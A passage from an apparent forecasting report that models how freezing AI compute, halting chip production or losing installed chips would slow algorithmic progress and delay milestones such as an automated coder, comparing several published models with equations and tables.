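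The calculation also leaves out experiments. Suppose AI systems do all the research labour but still need compute for experiments, and labour again has an exponent of 0.55. Progress then accelerates only if *β* is below 0.55. The frozen-compute solution still applies, with *β* − 0.55 in place of *β*. If *β* is 1, the gain over three years is 7.5-fold instead of 4.3-fold, so AI labour only partly offsets the slowdown. If *β* is 0.5, the gain is 37-fold, more than the 27-fold gain at the old rate. Whether a halt slows algorithmic progress at all therefore depends on modest differences in *β*, which is poorly measured.

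Tadepalli's model allows for the fact that AI systems don't yet do all the research. Efficiency gains supply more AI labour, but any tasks that people still have to do hold up the rest. Lasting acceleration therefore requires both efficiency and the share of tasks that AI can do to rise fast enough. Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency, which corresponds to *r*, at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an acceleration, and the model leaves out limits on compute for experiments.

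Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold in a form companies could measure, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to accelerate on fixed inputs, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise research productivity by that much. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which comes to 9% a point when spread over the 16 points Claude had gained since early 2025. Greenblatt's lower guess of the gain would make it less than 3% a point.

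Both figures are below the threshold, but they are averages over more than a year, and the authors think the return per point has been rising. If it has, the latest models could be closer to the threshold than these averages are.

### How compute can cap the speed of research

Greenblatt's formula has no upper limit, because enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Economists often use a more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, in which it may not:

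speed of research = [αE^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*E* is research compute and *L* is research labour. Both are set to 1 at today's level, so today's speed is also 1. The weight *α*, here 0.5, is the relative importance of compute, and *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *ρ* is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the speed approaches α^(1/ρ)E. With *ρ* at −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's speed, however many AI researchers a developer adds.

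| Research labour, relative to today | Speed if ρ = −0.4 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

Ideas would get harder to find even at the ceiling. In an extreme case, developers have unlimited AI labour from the first day of a halt, *ρ* is −0.4 and *β* is 1. Research starts at 5.7 times its old speed, and algorithms improve 7-fold in the first year instead of 3-fold. But they again improve linearly, reaching 20-fold after three years, compared with 27-fold at the old rate. Algorithms stay ahead of their old path for only about two and a half years. With *ρ* at −0.2, the lead lasts a little over four and a half years.

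### Is the ceiling too high to matter?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, reports that economists' estimates of *ρ* run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. Forethought argues that these estimates are a poor guide to AI research because they come from industries such as manufacturing, where the ratio of labour to equipment typically varied only about twofold. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI systems doing research could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

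Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible because abundant labour could save a lot of compute. Researchers could design each experiment better, run it at a smaller scale, stop it as soon as the result was clear and optimise all the code. Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them.

Forethought therefore puts *ρ* between −0.2 and 0 and concludes that the ceiling would make little difference until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. That seems too optimistic, because a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 32 times as fast if *ρ* is 0 but only 10 times as fast if it is −0.2, as the table shows. Forethought is more cautious in its forecast, giving a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

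The main reply is that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't make such experiments more plentiful, because developers use the same savings to train more capable models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both views using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, looking at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If research depends on raw compute, they estimate an elasticity of substitution (1/(1−ρ)) of 2.6, so labour can readily replace compute, and compute sets no ceiling on progress. The elasticity is about zero if research depends instead on the number of near-frontier experiments, in which case extra labour achieves nothing without more of them.

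The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Epoch AI later estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs.

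Forethought objects that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress, which is a good argument against a strict limit. In a halt, the largest training runs would eventually stop growing too, so the number of near-frontier experiments would hold steady. Even if labour could not replace these experiments at all, progress would continue, following the frozen-compute solution.

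Software progress could stop if new algorithms helped only in ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as training compute keeps up with them, so capability stagnates soon after compute does. But they add that researchers may have found so many methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to grow, and that in a long shortage researchers would look for methods that make better use of the chips they had, as university laboratories already do.

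Time also limits progress, however much compute is available. Ord points out that AI systems can speed up research only after someone has built and deployed them, and each round takes time. If each round has a minimum length, capabilities can still grow faster than exponentially, but they can't approach infinity at a fixed date, as they do in the simplest equations. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling of efficiency takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, so most of the acceleration would have to come from changes that don't need a new full training run, such as better post-training or faster code for running the models.

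Some parts of the software are also close to their limits. If a program uses half of a chip's rated speed, using the chip better can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce temporary spurts, in which AI systems quickly improve the parts they are good at, and further gains then depend on progress on the rest. For example, if two stages of training use equal amounts of compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, training as a whole still needs about half as much compute as before.

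### Evidence from AI-run research in 2026

No AI company has published a test in which it froze its research compute and measured what happened. The nearest evidence comes from small, fixed tasks, especially the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain, or about 6.5-fold a year. This shows that software can improve a great deal on a task of fixed size, but contributors often drew on published research, some of which may have needed far more compute than the contest.

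In July 2026, METR compared AI agents with people on the same task, counting the cost of running the agents and their experiments. A further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents found some improvements more cheaply than people could, but their progress nearly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars. People had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the contest, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so later models may do better.

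A separate experiment had a similar result. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that made about 700 overnight attempts to speed up the training of a GPT-2-level model. Twenty of the changes worked, and together they reduced training time by 11%. The improvements were small but real, since they also helped a network twice as deep.

AI's role inside the companies is growing much faster than these results suggest. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Both companies were also adding chips. In a halt, developers would have to take chips from experiments to run more AI researchers, so they could not expand this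 use of AI as freely.

The METR researchers who worked on the recursive self-improvement paper don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and METR's summary of the paper concludes that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. But if the halt began now, a slowdown seems more likely. The agents' gains ran out quickly on the only task where anyone has compared their costs with people's, and companies' reported productivity gains are still below the estimated threshold. This assessment could be outdated within a year or two if AI's share of research keeps rising at its 2026 pace.

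### When effective compute would stop rising

Effective compute grows as long as algorithms improve faster than chips fail. It peaks when the growth rate of efficiency falls to the depreciation rate *δ*.

If developers kept research compute constant by taking chips from customers as others failed, the peak would come after (1/δ − 1/g)/β years. With *δ* at 0.05, *g* at 1.1 and *β* at 1, that is 19 years. If research compute instead shrank along with the stock, algorithms would slow down sooner. Taking *λ* equal to *β*, the peak would come after

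ln(2g/(g + δ)) / (βδ)

years, or about 13 years with the same values. The table uses this second assumption and leaves out AI labour. Its last row replaces the constant rate with the gradual wear modelled on Titan.

| Loss of chips | Peak if β = 1 | Effective compute at the peak | Peak if β = 0.5 | Effective compute at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 5% a year | 13 years | 6 times the start | 26 years | 36 times |
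| Constant, 9% a year | 7 years | 3.6 times | 14 years | 13 times |
| Constant, 30% a year | 1.5 years | 1.5 times | 3 years | 2.2 times |
| Gradual wear, modelled on Titan | Just under 4 years | About 4 times | 4.5 years | 7 to 8 times |

The last row is the best guide to the peak, because gradual wear is the more plausible pattern after the third year. In that row, effective compute rises for about four years, to between 4 and 8 times its starting level. Without the halt, it would have grown 7.5-fold a year, or about 3,000-fold over the same period.

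In the Titan case, the date when effective compute peaks depends mainly on chip failures. Halving *β* almost doubles peak effective compute but delays the peak by less than a year, because failures are rising so steeply by then. Even if AI researchers somehow kept efficiency growing 3-fold a year, effective compute would peak after about seven years, when two thirds of the remaining chips would be failing each year.

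## How much delay do forecasting models give if compute stops growing?

In one forecasting model, freezing compute at the start of 2027 delays full automation of coding by nine years, while freezing it two years later delays it by only one. The delay depends mostly on how far away a milestone is when compute stops growing, and forecasters have changed their predicted dates considerably since that model was run.

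### Tying time horizon to compute

METR measures AI ability by time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew steadily. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* had argued that growth would slow because investors would fund expansion in steps, checking the results each time, and each step would take longer now that developers had to buy tens of thousands of chips.

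In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. Its growth rate is

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

where *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Under the law of idea production, the growth of *A* settles at λ/β times that of compute for experiments. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a developer's research compute, then

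growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, which then doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

This result holds only if *ε* stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has, because OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons both grew nearly exponentially from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. They also assume that labour, whether human or AI, cannot make up for missing experiments, which rules out a software-only acceleration. An appendix relaxes this assumption for human staff. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year and labour given about two thirds of the weight in research, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

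### The test on Llama and Qwen

If *ε* is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also had direct measurements on METR's tasks, though these were less careful than METR's usual measurements.

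Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. A single slope shared by every combination of model family and benchmark explained 90.6% of the variation within those groups (R²). The trend levelled off at the highest levels of compute, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with too little text for its size. They therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, which raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%. The adjusted slope is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long.

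That is reasonable evidence for a steady link between training compute and time horizon, although it comes from only two families and the relationship may still change. But the test holds algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence on whether algorithms improve only as fast as experiment compute allows, an assumption that matters more in a chip halt.

### Forecasts under OpenAI's projected spending

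Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. In this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

AI would reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would arrive seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If the growth rate of AI's time horizon (the length of tasks it can complete) halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would be a year late, and one due in 2032 would be four years late.

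The delays also grow if the trend on the Llama and Qwen chart is curved rather than straight. A curve with diminishing returns fits the data slightly better (R² of 0.972), and under it models would reach one-week tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

### Why a complete freeze needs a different calculation

If compute stops growing, the proportional formula implies that the horizon stops growing immediately. That is wrong even under the model's own assumptions, because its law of idea production lets algorithms keep improving on a constant amount of compute. The formula leaves out the transition between growth rates. Whitfill and colleagues justify this omission by noting that software's growth rate settles within months when its inputs grow fast.

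Near the new steady rate, the remaining gap halves every

ln 2 / (λ × growth rate of research compute)

years. With *λ* at 1, that is nine months when compute grows 2.5-fold a year and 20 months when it grows 1.5-fold. When compute doesn't grow at all, the half-life is infinite. Software growth then declines towards zero ever more slowly and never gets there.

A better calculation for a freeze combines the measured slope of 0.45 with the solution for algorithmic progress under frozen compute. The table shows the results, assuming that before the freeze compute grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improved 3-fold a year. The calculation leaves out labour and chip failures.

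| Rise in time horizon | Compute keeps growing | Frozen, algorithms keep their old pace | Frozen, β = 0.5 | Frozen, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9 months | 17 months | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 4-fold | 18 months | 33 months | 6.6 years | 18 years |
| 10-fold | 2.5 years | 4.6 years | 21 years | 144 years |

The waits are long because a tenfold rise in the horizon takes about 160 times as much effective compute. Horizons have recently grown faster than the first column implies, so comparing the columns is more useful than relying on the number of years in any one of them. The last column is hard to believe as a forecast, but it follows from a model in which nothing can substitute for experiments.

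### The AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Project's model, labour can make up for some of the missing compute. The model's main milestone before superintelligence is the Automated Coder, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. A later AI Futures Project post describes the milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

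The model also measures capability in effective compute, and originally used METR's horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Software efficiency again follows the law of idea production, but research effort now has two parts. One is how many experiments the company can run, which depends on both compute and coding labour. The other is "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.

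In 2026 one of the model's developers posted runs in which compute for training and experiments stops growing. The runs used the parameters favoured by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Under those parameters, the Automated Coder normally arrives in 2030 and superintelligence 16 months later. If growth stops at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039 and superintelligence well over five years after that. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, about a year late, and superintelligence four years after that.

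The developer also explained the result with a simplified calculation by hand. Experiment compute is now growing about 3-fold a year and human labour about 2-fold, and in the model these rates fall to about 2-fold and 1.5-fold by 2030. Ten times the compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, a figure that draws on interviews and surveys. A hundred times the coding labour only doubles research effort, but the developer raised this to threefold to allow for other research staff. Each year's extra compute therefore raises research effort by 30% to 55%, and each year's extra labour by 10% to 20%. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplies about 70% of the growth in effort, so if compute stops growing, effort grows at 30% of its old rate.

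Software progress slows gradually towards 30% of its normal speed. The developer estimated that it would average about half its normal speed over the first twelve years. With the same inputs, the law of idea production gives an average of 78% over the first two years and 49% over the first twelve. Training compute has also stopped growing, which removes roughly half of total progress, so total progress falls to about a quarter of its normal rate.

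This hand calculation ignores AI's contribution to the research. AI coders would reduce the slowdown by supplying much more labour. But in the model, coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold, because the company eventually has far more code than chips to run it on. The developer guessed that these two effects roughly cancel. The cap is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201, and it doesn't apply to research taste. With the parameters of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, the model gives a 38% chance that AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In that case, progress would speed up even on frozen compute, and a freeze could only postpone the acceleration.

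### Why two years make such a difference

If the freeze comes in 2029, the company has perhaps seven times as much compute as in 2027 and much less progress left to make before the Automated Coder. The Automated Coder is then only 14 months away, so it arrives while software is still improving at close to its normal speed. After a freeze in 2027, it is three years away, and most of the remaining progress has to happen after software improvement has slowed.

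A simpler model has the same pattern. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that research compute must quadruple to double the pace of research at a given level of capability. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so the capacity for research doubles every year. If compute freezes instead, a stretch of progress that would have taken *T* years takes

(2^T − 1) / ln 2

years. One year becomes 1.4 and three years become ten. The paper models only the period after the Automated Coder, but its formula comes close to the AI Futures runs, in which 1.2 years become 2.2 and three years become twelve. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, like the world's stock, three years would become about six and a half.

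A halt in chip production would cause less delay than a freeze of research compute on the same day, because the leading developers' compute could keep growing for perhaps half a year. Between the two AI Futures runs, each month the freeze is postponed makes the Automated Coder arrive about four months earlier on average. Half a year of continued growth could therefore shorten the delay by about two years.

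### The quarter-speed guess

The developer ran the model in response to a simpler estimate from another participant in the discussion, who guessed that without hardware growth, AI would progress at about a quarter of its present speed. If hardware growth directly accounts for half of all progress, stopping it leaves the half that comes from algorithms. If half of that algorithmic progress also depends on hardware growth, only a quarter of the total remains.

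The first half, software's share of progress, is within the range of published estimates. Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* lists shares of 35% from Epoch AI's website, about 50% from an informal estimate by Anson Ho, and 55% as Lifland's best guess. Halving those shares gives remaining speeds of 18% to 28%. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year and chips 2.5-fold, software's share is 66% and the remaining speed is 33%. The participant offered the second half only as a personal impression, and as perhaps slightly too low.

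If progress continues at a quarter of its old speed during a freeze, each year of the freeze delays it by nine months, and a milestone three years away takes twelve years to reach. This exactly matches the run with a freeze in 2027. For the freeze in 2029, the same rule turns 1.2 years into almost five, but the model gives 2.2. Assuming a constant speed is too pessimistic about the first two years and too optimistic after many years, because the slowdown in these models deepens with time unless AI takes over enough of the research.

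### The models compared

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* holds compute for experiments constant, but it starts when AI has already automated AI research and lets research labour grow in proportion to software. It examines how much faster progress could become, so it doesn't estimate the delay from a halt in compute growth.

| Model | What stops growing | Can AI labour replace compute? | Do chips wear out? | Delay |
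|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Nothing, but OpenAI's compute grows more slowly from about 2028 | No | No | 4 years for one-month tasks at 50% reliability, 7 years at 80% |
| The same model with a complete freeze and β = 0.5 | Research compute | No | No | 19 years for a tenfold longer horizon |
| AI Futures Model, freeze in 2027 | Training and experiment compute | Partly, with a 15-fold cap for coding | No | 9 years for the Automated Coder |
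| AI Futures Model, freeze in 2029 | Training and experiment compute | Partly, with a 15-fold cap for coding | No | 1 year for the Automated Coder |
| Quarter-speed guess | All compute | Not considered | No | 9 months per year of freeze |
| *Agreements Have a Clock*, with a freeze | Research compute | Only in that better models make research more productive | No | 5 months on a one-year stretch, 7 years on a three-year one |
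| Forethought | Experiment compute | Yes | No | None given |

None of the models accounts for chips wearing out, which matters little for a one-year delay but a lot for a nine-year one. After a permanent halt, about 55% of the stock would remain by 2039 if chips failed at 5% a year, and almost none if they aged like Titan's. In the Titan case, effective compute would peak after about four years, so an Automated Coder that needed twelve years of progress might never arrive without new chips.

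The AI Futures Model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and manufacture. A halt would block that gain too, so the developer thought the runs probably underestimate the delay between the Automated Coder and superintelligence.

### What has changed since the forecasts

The dates in the freeze runs are already outdated. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, down from their earlier estimate of five and a half. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

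The new dates greatly change the effect of a freeze at the start of 2027. If the Automated Coder is due in mid-2028, 18 months after the freeze begins, both the AI Futures runs and the simpler formula suggest a delay of one to two years. If it is due in mid-2030, it is further off than in the original run, and the delay would probably exceed nine years. A freeze would therefore widen the two-year gap between the forecasts to eight years or more.

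A later version of the model depends less on time horizon, because the AI Futures Project now also estimates the Automated Coder's date from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2, expects the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thinks an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. All three methods give similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the parameters for each.

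The new version also simulates the leading company's training run, because a better algorithm improves an AI model only once the company has trained with it. This makes progress after the Automated Coder somewhat slower. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes using the new version to study cuts in research compute, but the freeze runs predate this version. Its compute projections date from December 2025, and one of the modellers now expects higher investment. If that expectation is right, a freeze would interrupt faster growth than the model assumes.

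It is too early to check the main forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, since the slowdown they project doesn't begin until about 2028. However, recent estimates count against their assumption of steady growth in time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or about 7-fold growth a year, but left the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, or 3.6-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent rate even higher, at 10-fold a year compared with about 3-fold before 2024.

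If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, compute would have accelerated just as sharply. But in the OpenAI data that Whitfill and colleagues used, research compute grew at a nearly constant rate through 2025. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that developers got a temporary boost by moving compute into reinforcement learning, and expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending. The model by Whitfill and colleagues can't account for such a boost, because the boost depends on how developers use their compute as well as on how much they have.

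Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models fail too few of them for a precise estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

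AI may already have passed the forecast's milestones for some kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% reliability horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% reliability horizon of only hours or days. If that is right, a freeze now would come too late to delay AI's ability to do one-month tasks of this kind at 50% reliability, and would mainly slow gains in reliability and progress on work that is harder to check.

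## How does destroying installed chips compare with halting new ones?

Destroying nine tenths of the world's AI chips while factories kept making new ones would delay AI progress by only a few months. A halt in chip production would delay progress by less than that in the first year, and by far more afterwards. If both happened, progress might be about six times slower than under a halt alone until production resumed.

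### What survives the loss of chips

The sixfold figure comes from a 2026 analysis that used the AI Futures Model. In its scenario, a leading developer loses nine tenths of its research compute, adds no more, and cuts experiments, AI research agents and training runs by the same proportion. Progress slows by a median factor of about 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

The slowdown is measured against a developer whose compute has stopped growing, so it adds to any slowdown from the freeze itself.

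Earlier models of AI progress handle such a loss badly. *GATE* and the original AI Futures Model measure capability by multiplying all the training computation a developer has accumulated by the efficiency of its current algorithms. One way to represent a tenfold cut is to divide the accumulated computation by ten, but this overstates the slowdown. Capability falls tenfold overnight, although the developer still has its best AI model. An AI model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so copies are easy to keep elsewhere.

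The other way is to keep the accumulated computation and slow its growth. This understates the slowdown, because a new algorithm makes only later computation more valuable, but the multiplication also applies it to training runs that ended years before its discovery.

Suppose a developer has performed 100 units of training computation, can perform another 100 a year, and then finds algorithms that are twice as efficient. In a multiplicative model, its capability doubles at once. In practice, it has to perform 50 units with the new algorithms to add as much capability as all its earlier training did. That takes six months with all its chips, or five years if it has lost nine tenths of them.

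The 2026 analysis instead adds up each year's computation, multiplied by that year's algorithmic efficiency. The developer's best model reflects this total, called accumulated effective compute. Effective compute as used so far is the current stock of chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and it measures what the chips can do now. The two normally grow together, but losing chips immediately reduces current effective compute and does not reduce the accumulated total.

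This approach treats AI development as a single training run that never ends. The true slowdown could be larger, because developers sometimes start a new model from scratch, which would be much harder with a tenth of the chips. It could also be smaller, because some new methods get more out of old computation. For example, better post-training can improve an existing model using a small fraction of the compute in the original training run.

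### Where the sixfold slowdown comes from

Let *Q* be accumulated effective compute, *T* the rate of training computation and *S* algorithmic efficiency. Then

dQ/dt = TS

and *Q* grows at the proportional rate TS/Q. A tenfold cut divides *T* by ten and leaves *S* and *Q* as they were, so progress immediately becomes ten times slower.

It then partly recovers. Researchers keep improving the algorithms, so *TS* rises while *Q* hardly changes. The ratio of *TS* to *Q* climbs until *Q* again grows about as fast as *TS*, which grows at the same rate as *S* because *T* is constant.

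Algorithms follow the law of idea production, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also applies to AI research:

(dS/dt)/S = R S^(−β)

Here *R* is research effort and *β* again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

Q = T S^(1+β) / R

At the same level of capability, the developer's *Q* is the same before and after the cut. The cut divides *T* by 10 and *R* by a smaller factor *ρ*, because research effort doesn't depend only on compute. (This *ρ* is unrelated to the substitution parameter in the production function discussed earlier.) To reach the same *Q* after the cut, the developer needs algorithms that are (10/ρ)^(1/(1+β)) times as efficient.

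Its algorithms therefore improve more slowly for two reasons. It puts in *ρ* times less research effort, and it has already found more of the easy ideas. Together these make progress slower by a factor of

N = (ρ × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

For example, if *ρ* is 2.5 and *β* is 1, the developer needs algorithms twice as efficient as before to reach the same capability. Research effort is lower by a factor of 2.5, and each proportional improvement takes twice as much effort, so *N* is 5.

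If *β* is zero, ideas never get harder to find, and *N* equals *ρ*. If *β* is very large, algorithms hardly improve, so progress depends on raw training computation and *N* approaches 10.

Setting the two growth rates equal is an approximation. When *β* is above zero and research effort is constant, the growth of *S* keeps slowing, and *Q* grows 1 + *β* times as fast as *S*. That factor is the same before and after the cut, so it cancels.

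### How uncertain is the slowdown?

| Fall in research effort after a tenfold cut in compute | Slowdown if β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 4.5-fold | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| 6-fold | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The 2.5-fold row uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of how research responds to compute today. The model's median slowdown is higher than that row's values for *β* between 0.5 and 1, probably because research depends more on compute once AI supplies plenty of labour. In the model's default settings, research output then rises with experiment compute to the power of 0.65, so a tenfold cut would reduce output about 4.5-fold. Consistent with this explanation, the median slowdown in the simulations is about 5 when the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, while people still do much of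 the work.

The largest source of uncertainty is how fast algorithms are improving now. For a given growth rate of research effort, faster improvement means that the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly, so *β* is lower and losing chips matters less. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, while the tenfold-cut analysis suggests about 10-fold. If research effort triples each year, those rates imply a *β* of about 0.9 and 0.5, respectively. With *ρ* at 2.5, the corresponding slowdowns are 4.8 and 3.9.

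Whitfill and Wu tested two models of research, whose results differ more sharply. In the first, labour can readily replace compute. If the two inputs have equal weight, research effort falls only about 2.2-fold, and progress slows by a factor of 4.7 when *β* is 1. In the second, labour can't replace near-frontier experiments. A developer with a tenth of its chips could run only a tenth as many of these experiments, so progress would be ten times slower whatever the value of *β*.

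The low end of the published interval seems less likely than the high end. A slowdown of 3.5 requires both a weak response to compute and a low *β*. AI systems that do research might make up for some lost experiments, but they would also have lost most of the chips they run on.

### Destruction and a halt side by side

The table below uses the equations for *Q* and *S* to compare a halt with a loss of chips from the same starting point. In this comparison, compute grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improved 3-fold a year before the disturbance, and *β* is 1. Research effort falls 2.5-fold when compute falls tenfold. In the columns with a halt, staff numbers also stop growing, and no chips fail. The calculations leave out any speedup from AI researchers.

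| Rise in accumulated effective compute | No disturbance | 90% of chips lost, output continues | Halt, no chips lost | Halt and 90% of chips lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 months | 8 months | 5 months | 3 years |
| 10-fold | 14 months | 17 months | 2.1 years | 12 years |
| 100-fold | 2.3 years | 2.4 years | 8.6 years | 45 years |

Destroying installed chips immediately sets the developer back by about four months. New chips restore the stock to its old size in about eight months, and the delay shrinks to two months. Halting production of new chips has almost no effect at first, but the delay it causes keeps growing. After about 13 months it equals the delay from destroying installed chips, and from then on it is longer.

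If installed chips are destroyed and production also halts, the destroyed chips are never replaced. The first doubling then takes more than seven times as long as under a halt alone, because progress starts ten times slower and recovers gradually. A hundredfold rise takes about five times as long, close to the formula's result for these values.

In the freeze run described earlier where compute stopped growing at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder took 2.2 years to arrive instead of 1.2. If the developer had also lost nine tenths of its compute, and progress had been five times slower as a result, the Automated Coder would have taken about 11 years. This estimate roughly combines results from two versions of the model, but it shows how much the outcome depends on whether any new chips arrive.

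### A model of destroyed compute

A separate 2026 model estimates how long attacks on computing infrastructure would delay superintelligence in the United States and China. It forecasts when each country would reach a target level of effective compute for a training run, then repeats the forecast with some of the compute removed. Its equations for software progress also come from the AI Futures Project.

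Losing 50% to 90% of current compute has very little effect in this model as long as chip production continues, because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones.

Halting chip production causes a peak delay almost ten times as large as destroying installed chips does. Most of the compute for a future training run would come from chips that have not been made yet, so a halt removes far more of it than destroying every chip in service today would.

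A halt in chip production delays progress most when the target is still years away. Once a country has installed most of the chips it needs, a halt deprives it of few chips it would have used, so the delay is shorter. Evidence that superintelligence is close would tend to appear at about the same time.

Losing installed chips and chip output together barely raises the peak delay, but the effect fades more slowly. A country that has just lost most of its chips depends on new ones again, so a halt matters even late in development. Delays are longest in runs where most new chips are also lost as they enter service. Research has diminishing returns to compute, so the last few per cent of chips remaining contribute more per chip than the rest, and losing them adds the most delay.

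### Concentrating the surviving compute

In the model, a country could nearly cancel the delay from losing installed chips and chip output together by giving most of its remaining chips to one project. The author assumes that the leading project receives nine tenths of the surviving compute and of all later additions, and uses all of it for research.

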